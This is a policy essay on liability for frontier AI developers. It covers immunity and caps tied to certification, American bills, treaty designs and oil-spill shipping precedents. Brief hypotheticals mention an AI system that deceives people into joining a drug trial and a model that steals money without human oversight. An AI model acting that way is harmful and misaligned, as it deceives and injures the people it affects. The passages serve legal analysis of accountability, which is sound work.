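Under strict liability, skipping the tests now leaves a developer $60 million better off than taking extra care, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them, and each faces an expected bill of $200 million, compared with $140 million if both had taken extra care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Friedman uses in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* to explain why frontier developers cut corners even if all of them would prefer to be careful.

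Immunity would stop this race. A large developer that gets certified while its rival rushes ahead pays $50 million for the standard and loses $120 million in profit. That total of $170 million is less than the $200 million it risks by skipping certification, so both developers get certified. The reward makes a large developer more careful in a race, although it made the developer less careful when it was alone. But it does not stop two medium developers from racing, because they have only $80 million at stake. A standard that binds everyone would stop both races and could leave strict liability in place.

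Trout believes that racing distorts safety decisions more than a lack of money to pay claims does. This surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated the lack of money as the main problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition about two people, but if it is right, any financial reward would probably have little effect, because someone who ignores a possible $20 billion loss is unlikely to care much about a discount on it. The common floor would then matter far more than the liability reward attached to it.

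Competition can make products safer when customers notice the faults. Developers have a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, but less reason to prevent rare disasters, which do not show up in product reviews. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the supplier could invest too little because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. An international standard would therefore do the most good if it applied to the developer of the underlying model and concentrated on catastrophes.

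A treaty would also let developers use one certificate in many countries. The medium developer will pay up to $80 million for protection. If three countries each wanted their own certificate, and the first cost $50 million and the other two $20 million each, the total would be $90 million and the developer would seek none of them. Insurers would benefit too, because they could compare developers in different countries by the same test.

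Wide membership matters even more. Suppose countries that would suffer 60 per cent of the losses join the treaty and grant immunity. Victims in the other countries could still claim $4 billion, which is everything the medium developer has. Meeting the standard would cost the developer $50 million and cut its expected damages by only $40 million, from $80 million to $40 million, so it would still not comply. It would get certified only if claims outside the treaty fell below $3 billion, so members must account for more than 70 per cent of the losses. For the same reason, a country that offers a safe harbour on its own may get very little extra safety from judgment-proof developers that sell worldwide.

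Once developers have certificates, they gain from each new member country, so they have a reason to lobby their own governments and their customers' governments to ratify. Companies that want the protection will also want an easy standard, which is a danger for the people who write it. But some countries may stay out to attract developers that want no standard at all. The law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that lawsuits alone cannot prevent this. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Such a treaty would not need a safety standard.

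### Weil and Trout on how much a developer should owe

Weil wants liability to follow risk as closely as possible. Strict liability does this for harms a developer can pay for. It also encourages developers to look for new precautions, whereas fault-based liability only requires them to adopt established ones. Insurance requirements would grow with a model's dangerous abilities, so deploying a riskier model would immediately cost the developer more.

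Liability is hardest to apply to a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it. Weil would charge developers for that risk through punitive damages, which are added to compensation, when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant another $20 million. Weil admits that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, that they dislike awards this far above compensation, and that the 0.2 per cent would be very hard to estimate. The plan also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe. A certificate that capped liability at $1.5 billion would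 cut this award by about a quarter, and full immunity would remove both the award and the warning it gives developers.

Weil and Arnold oppose safe harbours for developers that merely publish information and let outsiders test their models. They argue that such protection would be historically unusual and would greatly weaken developers' incentive to do anything the rules do not expressly require. They would still let developers use compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

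In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models should be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, with compulsory insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so victims would recover more under a cap set well above its assets and backed by insurance than from an unlimited claim it cannot pay. Insurers could also act as a kind of regulator, as they do in the American nuclear industry, where their engineers inspect the plants. Trout argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, and expects that raising the cap much beyond, say, $200 billion would lead developers to do less business without making them more careful.

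This reasoning holds in the three-developer example. A $9 billion cap, with matching insurance priced on actual care, would still lead all three to take extra care, because the last worthwhile precaution pays for itself once liability reaches $8 billion. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for real AI models. Weil therefore rejects the nuclear model for AI, since engineers know how to make a reactor safe but no one knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. If fear of huge liability leads developers to scale back, that may be the right result.

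The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that liability can deter too much activity when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. In such cases, they say, it can be worthwhile to set safety standards in advance and let compliance reduce penalties or, in some situations, rule out lawsuits entirely. Suppose the large developer expects $100 million in profit from a model before safety and liability costs. Under strict liability it would pay at least $140 million, so it keeps the model off the market. With immunity it pays $50 million and releases the model. If the model is worth $300 million to society, including the profit, society gains $150 million after the costs of care and accidents. If it is worth only $120 million, society loses $30 million. The case for immunity thus depends on a benefit that the treaty's drafters would have to estimate for models that do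 not exist yet. Weil would rather fund useful kinds of AI through grants or prizes and leave developers' liability for harm unchanged.

Neither Weil nor Trout would make the limit depend on a certificate. Trout's cap would cover every frontier developer, certified or not, much as the nuclear treaties protect operators regardless of compliance.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers pay any damages that a bankrupt rival cannot. American states use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

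In the example, this would give rivals a reason to want the small developer to take precautions. If it takes none, an accident would leave $8 billion unpaid, and the rivals' expected bill is $160 million. If it met the standard, that bill would fall by half, to $80 million. The standard's precautions cost $50 million, so the rivals would gain even if they paid for the precautions themselves. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer.

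A treaty could add certification to the formula and give certified developers a smaller share of the liability. Uncertified rivals would cover the difference, and victims would still be paid as long as the group had the money. However, a mistaken certificate would shift costs onto more careful companies, and a $1 trillion catastrophe could bankrupt several developers at once. The scheme would also be much harder to run between countries than within one. The US government would have to make American developers pay for a disaster that a Chinese developer caused, and the Chinese government would have to make its developers pay for American ones.

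## Proposals to protect certified AI developers and burden the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify by holding the developers on its territory to agreed minimum safety standards. Members would enforce the scheme through trade restrictions, not liability. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries the specialised chips needed to train models.

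If Canada held a certificate, the developer in the payments case could sell its model in Brazil and Indonesia. The certificate would not affect liability for the accident, which courts in those countries would decide under their ordinary law.

To add a liability rule, the members would have to agree on a legal effect, such as the $1.5 billion cap, and write it into their own law. They would also have to connect the country's certificate to the developer. Canada's certificate shows only that Canada supervises AI competently, not that a particular developer passed its tests. If the cap protected every developer in a certified country, it would protect even those that had broken Canadian rules. The alternative is for the Canadian regulator to certify each developer, and for courts in Brasília and Jakarta to accept its findings.

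If the organization withdrew Canada's certificate because the Canadian regulator had too few inspectors, even a careful developer there would lose its liability cap. The treaty could let existing protection run for another year, but then victims would bear the risk of the weak supervision.

Unlike liability, a trade ban works on judgment-proof companies, because a small developer that could never pay damages would still lose its foreign customers. The ban is harder to enforce on ordinary goods, since a customs officer cannot tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to design the brakes.

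National proposals go further into the details of liability, because one legislature can control both the certificate and the law on damages.

### Private certifiers and misuse by customers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (private claims for compensation) when users cause harm by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier found that it no longer complied.

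Under this plan, the hospital network would have no claim unless leaving out the $300,000 monitor was grossly negligent, because the attackers were users misusing the model. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards worth encouraging, so a good certifier might have required a monitor. But several certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the developer could have chosen one that didn't require it. The plan includes measures to stop certifiers from competing to be lenient, and the hospital network's case would depend on how well they worked. In the payments case, Ball's protection would not apply because the banks used the model as its developer intended.

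Ball leaves civil rights and consumer protection law untouched because the certifiers would focus on physical harm and property loss. If they later also checked for algorithmic bias, developers would get matching protection from civil rights claims. A treaty could apply that principle more strictly, in victims' favour, by limiting protection to the dangers the standard addresses. The hospital network could then sue, because the standard did not address attacks split across many requests.

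Ball would also certify the company instead of the model. Developers update their models almost weekly, and rules that applied only above a set amount of training computation would have missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from later training. A company certificate would still be valid after the June update in the payments case, but a court would learn less from it about the model that caused the loss.

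Fathom, a non-profit where Ball is a fellow, has taken the idea to state legislatures. It backed California's SB 813, which would have given some legal immunity to developers who volunteered for certification by independent panels. The bill did not pass in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios that a refined version with a different type of legal protection would follow in 2026. Freedman also expected similar bills in two other states. Under Fathom's plan, a developer would seek a certificate for a particular area of risk, such as children's safety, which would make it easier to match the protection to what the certifier examined.

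### Immunity for publishing safety documents

Two American bills would protect developers without requiring a certificate. One is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 as *S. 2081* (2025). It would make developers immune from civil claims over errors by AI products that professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before release, keep them up to date, and warn professionals about known failures. The first document, a model card, describes the product's training data, tests and limits. The second, a model specification, sets out the basic instructions that shape the model's behaviour.

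No outside body would check the documents, so a court would have to judge them after an accident. One of the bill's requirements is that a model card be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's "industry peers", so a poor card would meet that requirement if the whole industry tested its products poorly.

A developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or with wilful misconduct, and could lose it by updating its documents late. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its medical model overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs. It has 30 days to revise its documents. If a patient takes the drugs on 20 March, the developer stays immune unless it was reckless not to warn doctors sooner. If it has still published nothing by 15 April, and another patient then falls ill because the doctor had no warning, the developer loses its immunity for that injury. The immunity would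 not cover the doctor, so either patient could still sue the doctor.

The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It had not become law by 1 December 2025, when it was meant to take effect, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 covers much larger accidents. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, it would apply to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

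Under this threshold, a developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the same carelessness led to $1.1 billion of damage. Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pay $1.1 billion, so a limit at this level is hard to defend on the ground that no company could pay for the largest disasters.

A developer could also satisfy the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by making an agreement with a US federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, *SB3444* (2026). According to PPC Land, such an agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for research and testing.

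The European option is the closest any of these bills comes to an international link, because an EU standard would help decide what victims could recover in Illinois. The link is loose, because the synopsis grants the protection to a developer that agrees to be bound by the standard and does not make it depend on compliance. The EU itself does not offer this protection, and its product liability directive forbids caps on what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A developer could therefore gain immunity in Illinois by promising to follow EU rules that leave it liable in Europe.

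The two systems also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, while the Illinois bill covers models starting at 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs. Some developers that must follow the European rules would therefore get no protection under the Illinois bill.

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of its global affairs team, testified that inconsistent state rules create friction without improving safety much. Anthropic opposed it. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which campaigns against such exemptions, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed them, though a campaign group that asks about exempting companies from liability is likely to get that answer. The sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, told Politico in April that the final bill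 was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping relief. In September, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) still described it as a bill. It will also lapse in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it first.

### A liability cap in return for federal certification

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) suggests capping certified developers' liability instead of granting them immunity. A federal body would certify developers that followed a stronger version of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute. This version would require developers to record how they dealt with emerging dangers and why they accepted particular risks. The paper bases this requirement on research into the Fukushima disaster, which found that Japan's nuclear industry had followed formal procedures while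 overlooking uncomfortable facts.

The cap would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, and the paper cites the Price-Anderson Act as proof that this can work. This is weak evidence because an American reactor operator needs a licence whether or not it wants the cap. The act therefore cannot show that a cap persuades companies to adopt a standard they could refuse.

Kierans and colleagues disagree with Ball about misuse. They argue that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems even if others misuse them, just as nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets someone else cause harm. Under their approach, the hospital network could sue and recover up to the cap. They also note that standards already affect American negligence cases without any new statute. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although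 few tugboats did. A developer that ignored the NIST framework might likewise be found negligent, even if its rivals had ignored it too.

### Strict liability whatever the industry practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that meets thresholds close to those in the Illinois bill, which uses them to the opposite effect. The thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage over a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Existing law would govern smaller accidents.

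The bill declares the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts also apply to blasting with explosives. Its findings state that compliance with industry practice makes no difference, so a certificate could not reduce a developer's liability under the bill. Developers also could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

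Victims could demand the full sum from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. Companies that only use the model or build products on it would owe nothing under the bill, although they could still be liable under other laws. Contracts requiring them to cover the developer's liability would be void. The nuclear conventions, by contrast, direct claims to the operator.

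The bill requires no insurance and creates no compensation fund, so it would do little about judgment-proof developers.

The bill is a template, so it has no force until a state adopts it. Some members of Congress have similar goals. A House Democrat released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

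### A federal bill that protects the verifier

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require the biggest AI developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. Fathom uses the same term for its certifiers. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Developers that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

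The bill would not protect developers from lawsuits by victims. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, but would leave generally applicable state laws in place, which should include ordinary negligence law. If Illinois had adopted SB 3444, the federal bill would probably end the protection it gives developers, because SB 3444 would stop applying once federal law imposed overlapping requirements.

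A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from any model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the bill's requirements and the government's guidance could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of wilful misconduct, which amounts to a conclusive compliance defence. If a model acting without human oversight stole $2 billion from bank accounts, the victims could not sue the verifier, even if it had lied in its report, because their losses were only financial. The immunity would probably not cover the mistaken transfers in the payments case, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes crimes such as theft but not errors of this kind.

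Without this immunity, few firms might be willing to act as verifiers, because a verifier might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could cause billions in damage. The government could revoke a careless verifier's licence, and victims could still sue the developer. But if a treaty also capped the developer's liability, nobody would have to compensate victims for losses above the cap.

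Obernolte proposed the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One required transparency, incident reports and outside audits, so it was probably the FRONTIER Act. The bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

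The table below applies these designs to the two accidents, assuming that the developer met each one's conditions and was careless but not reckless.

| Design | Hospital network's $40 million claim | Payment victims' $6 billion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Barred | Ordinary law |
| Kierans and colleagues | Allowed up to the cap | Allowed up to the cap |
| RISE Act | Ordinary law | Probably ordinary law |
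| Illinois SB 3444 | Ordinary law | Probably ordinary law, because a payment mistake is not normally a crime |
| Future of Life Institute | Ordinary law, unless the attack disrupted critical infrastructure | Strict liability, if misdirected money counts as property damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |

Neither immunity bill would probably cover either accident. A treaty that gave developers certainty about their liability for accidents like these would need to protect them much more broadly than either bill does, and victims would lose correspondingly more.

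### The September 2026 dispute over liability exemptions

In March 2026 the Trump administration published recommendations that Congress give AI developers some protection from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In them, it warned against "open-ended liability", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

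By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was arguing against liability protection for AI developers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the leading developers to slow down together. He asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could discuss safety standards. Three days later Bessent told a House committee to be wary of liability exemptions, arguing that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in a television interview the following week, Bessent accused the companies of warning that they might destroy the world and then asking for "a liability shield".

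An antitrust waiver would protect companies that agreed on safety rules from being accused of running a cartel, but victims such as the hospital network could still sue them. Wright's account of the essay mentions no request for protection from victims' claims. Bessent mentioned a warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which matches the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the risk low and gave 10 per cent as the upper limit. OpenAI had made the clearest request for immunity by supporting the Illinois bill that Anthropic opposed.

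Bessent also objected that the waiver itself could let a few private companies shape policy for everyone. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that the company did not currently think a waiver was necessary, and OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless endorsed Amodei's essay. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the company's approach in Illinois, saying it wanted a consistent framework with penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York. Such penalties give developers a reason to follow the rules but do not compensate victims.

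In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Bessent had also helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Supervision combined with full liability is close to what Schmitz recommends based on an economic model. But full liability helps victims only if they can win their cases under the law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that some legal experts question whether existing law is strong enough, and few precedents settle how a developer and its customer should share the blame.

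### Lighter penalties for reporting incidents

In October the president's new AI task force warned that developers must disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) that, at a closed White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged agencies to relax enforcement over cybersecurity failures so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The officials suggested limiting regulatory liability for 12 months or longer, and argued that existing enforcement thresholds might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

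The account rests on one anonymous official, and other reports describe the beneficiaries differently. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, refers to providers of critical infrastructure, who are more often the victims of attacks. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. The White House therefore appears to favour leniency from regulators, but agencies would still have to act on the officials' advice. None of the reports describes a limit on what victims can claim, so the idea is compatible with Bessent's position.

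Here the reward depends on reporting and requires no certificate. The FRONTIER Act is stricter, requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and fining those that do not. A treaty could combine these approaches by making reports compulsory and reducing regulators' fines for companies that report promptly. Certifiers would then learn about new attack methods sooner. If another developer had already reported attackers splitting a job into hundreds of requests, the standard in the hospital case might have required the monitor.

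But a developer fears lawsuits as well as fines. If it reports the attack, the hospital network's lawyers may use the report to win $40 million. The treaty could keep the report out of court but still let judges order disclosure of the logs and emails behind it. The network would then be no worse off than if the developer had stayed silent, and the certifiers would know about the attack.

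## Losing the benefit of a cap in shipping and oil pollution law

Governments that cap certified developers' liability must also decide when a developer loses the cap. Shipping law has dealt with that question for about a century. The CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, describes how countries whose laws already favoured shipowners agreed a common treaty in 1924 and another in 1957. The 1957 treaty set a single limit, based on the ship's tonnage, for all claims arising from an accident.

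The 1969 Civil Liability Convention made tanker owners strictly liable for oil spills up to a cap and required them to carry insurance. A 1971 treaty created the International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund (the IOPC Fund), which collects money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea and pays victims what the owner does not. Between 1978 and 2002, the Fund also reimbursed owners, but only if they had complied with certain safety conventions. That scheme is the closest precedent for tying an AI developer's liability to a safety standard.

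### When ordinary carelessness broke the cap

Under the 1957 and 1969 conventions, an owner lost its cap if the accident resulted from the owner's "actual fault or privity". Privity means knowing in advance about someone else's wrongful act and consenting to it. An owner kept the cap if a careless captain hit a rock, but lost it if the owner itself had been careless, for instance by sending the ship out with a radar it knew was broken.

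The Fund had to apply this test to the tanker Braer, which ran aground on Shetland in January 1993 with 84,700 tonnes of crude oil. Steel pipes stored on deck had broken loose in a gale and damaged the air vents of the diesel tanks. Seawater got into the diesel, the engine stopped, and the ship drifted ashore. The engine was running on diesel only because the boiler that heated the ship's normal heavy fuel had failed. Two months earlier, the chief engineer had sent the managing company a list of essential repairs. A manager visited in December and postponed some of the repairs until after the voyage to Quebec.

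The IOPC Fund asked two senior Scottish advocates whether the owner of the Braer could still limit its liability. Their advice, set out in the Fund's *Braer Incident* (1995), shows how demanding the old test was. To keep the cap, the owner had to prove that its own fault had not contributed to the spill, even as one cause among several. Handing the ship to a management company did not protect the owner, because the manager's fault counted as the owner's. Appointing a competent captain was not enough either. Some matters needed attention from the board, followed by clear instructions to the ship and checks that the crew obeyed them, on the assumption that crews are sometimes careless.

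The owner's main protection was that the fault had to belong to the company's "directing mind", usually a director. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter reports an English case in which a captain on the shore staff of the shipping company Polsteam was at fault. The judge held that this was not Polsteam's own fault, because neither the captain nor the captain's staff directed the company. The people who did direct it had recognised the dangers of using radar in fog and impressed them on the masters of its ships, which was reasonable given that the company ran about a hundred ships.

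In the Braer case, the Fund's technical experts believed that the owner knew the ship was unseaworthy. But British investigators had found that the ship had valid certificates and no known significant deficiencies when it sailed, and that the managers were working through a backlog of repairs. The advocates concluded that the Fund had an arguable case with "at least some prospect of success", which in lawyers' usage means that it would probably lose.

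### A harder test in exchange for a bigger cap

By then governments had abandoned this test for most shipping accidents. A 1976 convention replaced it for general maritime claims, and the 1992 version of the Civil Liability Convention did the same for oil. The IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* reproduces the current wording, under which an owner loses the cap only if the damage resulted from its "personal act or omission" and the owner either meant to cause that damage or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result".

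Each part of that sentence makes it harder for victims to get past the cap. Carelessness, however serious, is no longer enough. The owner must have actually known that damage of this kind would probably happen. It is not enough that the owner knew it might happen, or that a sensible owner would have known. The burden of proof has also moved, so the cap stands until someone proves that the owner behaved this way.

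The Braer shows the effect. Its managers knew about the boiler problem, but they sent the ship across the Atlantic with their own crew and one of their superintendents on board, so they presumably expected it to arrive safely. The Fund could at least argue under the old test that a prudent owner would have repaired the boiler first, but it would have had almost no argument under the 1992 test.

The advocates suggested that the law changed "perhaps as a result" of court decisions that disappointed shipowners and their insurers, who had expected the cap to hold in most circumstances. Judges had traced many mistakes once seen as pure navigation errors to the owner's failure to supervise. Owners accepted a higher cap in return for one that was harder to break.

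The oil treaties state their caps in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about £0.96 each at the end of 1995. The table applies these caps to a 50,000-ton tanker, and its figures are approximate because the conventions measure tonnage slightly differently.

| Rules | Cap | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 convention, in the units adopted in 1976 | 6.65 million SDR | Owner's actual fault or privity |
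| 1992 convention, as first adopted | 21.9 million SDR | Owner's personal intent, or recklessness with knowledge |
| 1992 convention, spills since November 2003 | 32.9 million SDR | Owner's personal intent, or recklessness with knowledge |

Whether victims gained from the change depends on how often they could have broken the old cap. Suppose a spill causes 100 million SDR of damage, no compensation fund exists, and the owner can pay in full. Victims would prefer the old rule only if they had better than about a one in six chance of breaking its 6.65 million SDR cap, because the new rule gives them a certain 21.9 million. Many owners could not pay in full, though, and against them the higher cap, backed by compulsory insurance, is worth much more than the right to argue about fault.

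### What victims get when the cap breaks

The Braer's owner, the Braer Corporation, had ceased to exist by March 1994, and American lawyers working for the Fund could find no assets worth pursuing. In December 1995 the Fund's governing committee decided not to challenge the cap. The main reason, according to the IOPC Fund's *Record of Decisions of the Forty-Sixth Session of the Executive Committee* (1995), was that the Fund was unlikely to recover any significant amount. Canada dissented, arguing that there was enough evidence of the owner's fault.

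Claiming against the insurer instead of the owner does not avoid the cap. An English judgment published by The National Archives summarises the 1969 rule, under which the insurer can rely on the cap even when the owner has lost it through fault. The 1992 convention keeps that rule. Shipowners often buy more cover than the treaties require, so the Fund also looked at the Braer's extra policy with the Skuld Club, one of the mutual associations through which shipowners insure each other. The policy covered oil pollution up to $500 million, but under its "pay to be paid" clause, the club owed the owner only what the owner had already paid to victims. If the owner had no money to pay them, the club owed nothing. British courts had upheld such clauses.

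The Skuld policy also excluded losses that the owner caused intentionally or recklessly. Under the old test, a careless owner might lose its cap but keep its insurance, which could have helped victims. A Norwegian professor advised the Fund that the club might then owe money above the cap if a Norwegian court could hear the case, but firmly concluded that no Norwegian court could. The 1992 test nearly rules this situation out, because the conduct that breaks the cap is now much the same as the conduct that cancels the extra insurance. Victims who prove recklessness may therefore win an unlimited claim against a company whose only ship has sunk.

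The Prestige is the best-known case in which a court removed a shipowner's liability cap. The tanker broke up and sank off Spain in 2002, spilling 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. According to the Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023), the Spanish Supreme Court held in January 2016 that the master was criminally liable for damage to the environment, that the owner was liable without limit, and that the owner's insurer, the London P&I Club, was liable up to its policy limit of $1,000 million. Under the 1992 rules, the court could remove the cap only for intent, or for recklessness with knowledge. In December 2018 the court awarded €1,439.08 million, more than sixty times the cap of about 18.9 million SDR (some €23 million) for a ship of the Prestige's size, 42,820 tons.

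The Prestige case shows that courts can set aside the modern cap, but it is weak evidence that victims can rely on them to do so. The ruling came more than thirteen years after the spill, and a lower Spanish court had acquitted the master of the environmental crime in 2013. The insurer has fought its liability in the English courts, which enforce pay-to-be-paid clauses. The IOPC Fund owed no more than its ordinary maximum, which for a 2002 spill was 135 million SDR including the owner's share.

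Unlike one-ship tanker companies, Alphabet and Microsoft have large assets, so an uncapped judgment against either would be worth a great deal. For a developer that could pay only $4 billion, like the medium-sized one in the earlier example, breaking a $1.5 billion cap would add at most $2.5 billion in compensation, however large the accident. A developer that moved its riskiest model into a subsidiary with few assets would be in the same position as the Braer Corporation.

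### Safety records as evidence of what the owner knew

The modern test depends on what a company's leaders knew. In the Braer case, the Fund could not obtain the chief engineer's letter, which was the most useful evidence of what they knew.

A later safety rule, the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, makes such gaps harder to explain. It became compulsory for tankers in July 1998 as part of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). A shipping company must run a written safety management system, keep maintenance records and carry out internal audits. Crews must report defects, accidents and hazardous situations to the company, which has to investigate them and put them right. The company must also name at least one person on shore with direct access to the highest level of management.

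If the Braer had sailed under the Code, the engineer's list of repairs would have entered the system as defect reports, and the person on shore would have had a duty to follow them up and a direct line to the directors. A claimant who obtained the file could show when the company learned of each defect, who decided to postpone the repair, and whether the directors heard about it. If the file did not exist, the company would have to explain why it had broken the Code. The directors' old excuse that they knew nothing about conditions on board would be either untrue or a sign that the company had not followed the Code.

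Defect reports sent to the person on shore are of limited help to claimants. That person is usually not the company's directing mind, so a report that went no further does not show that the directors knew anything. A report that did reach them shows that they knew about a defective boiler, but the 1992 test requires them to have known that a spill would probably follow. A company that receives hundreds of defect reports a year and has no spills has some reason to think that any one defect will not lead to one.

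Good records can also protect an owner. The Sea Empress ran aground off Wales in 1996 because of a series of navigation errors. In April 1998 the Fund's committee decided not to challenge the cap, partly because the owner had "an efficient system and standing orders" to prevent such errors (IOPC Funds, *Decision ID*, 1998). That was a few months before the Code became compulsory, and the cap was easier to break then, so an owner with a well-kept system is in an even stronger position now.

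### A partial refund for owners who obeyed the safety conventions

Breaking a cap is a drastic remedy that either exposes the owner to the whole loss or does nothing. The oil treaties once had a milder one. Under the IOPC Funds' *1971 Fund Convention* (1971), the Fund aimed to compensate victims. It also aimed to relieve shipowners of part of the burden that strict liability had placed on them, on conditions "designed to ensure compliance with safety at sea and other conventions".

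Article 5(1) put this into practice by having the Fund reimburse the owner or its insurer for the top part of the owner's capped liability, from 100 to 133 SDR per ton in the units adopted in 1976. For a 50,000-ton ship, the cap was 6.65 million SDR and the owner's side bore the first 5 million, so the refund could be up to 1.65 million SDR, or about £1.6 million at 1995 rates. Both per-ton figures also had overall ceilings, so the refund could never exceed about 5.7 million SDR, even for the largest tankers.

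Suppose this ship spills oil and causes 20 million SDR of damage. Whether or not the owner qualifies, victims receive the full 20 million, with 6.65 million from the owner's insurer and 13.35 million from the Fund. If the owner qualifies, the Fund then returns 1.65 million to the insurer, so shipping pays 5 million and the oil companies that finance the Fund pay 15 million. If the owner does not qualify, the split stays at 6.65 million and 13.35 million.

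This arrangement avoided a problem with most of the designs in the American bills, which reward the developer by reducing victims' compensation. The shipowner's reward came from another part of the industry, and any dispute over the owner's safety record was between the Fund and an insurer, over who should bear the cost of compensation that victims had already received.

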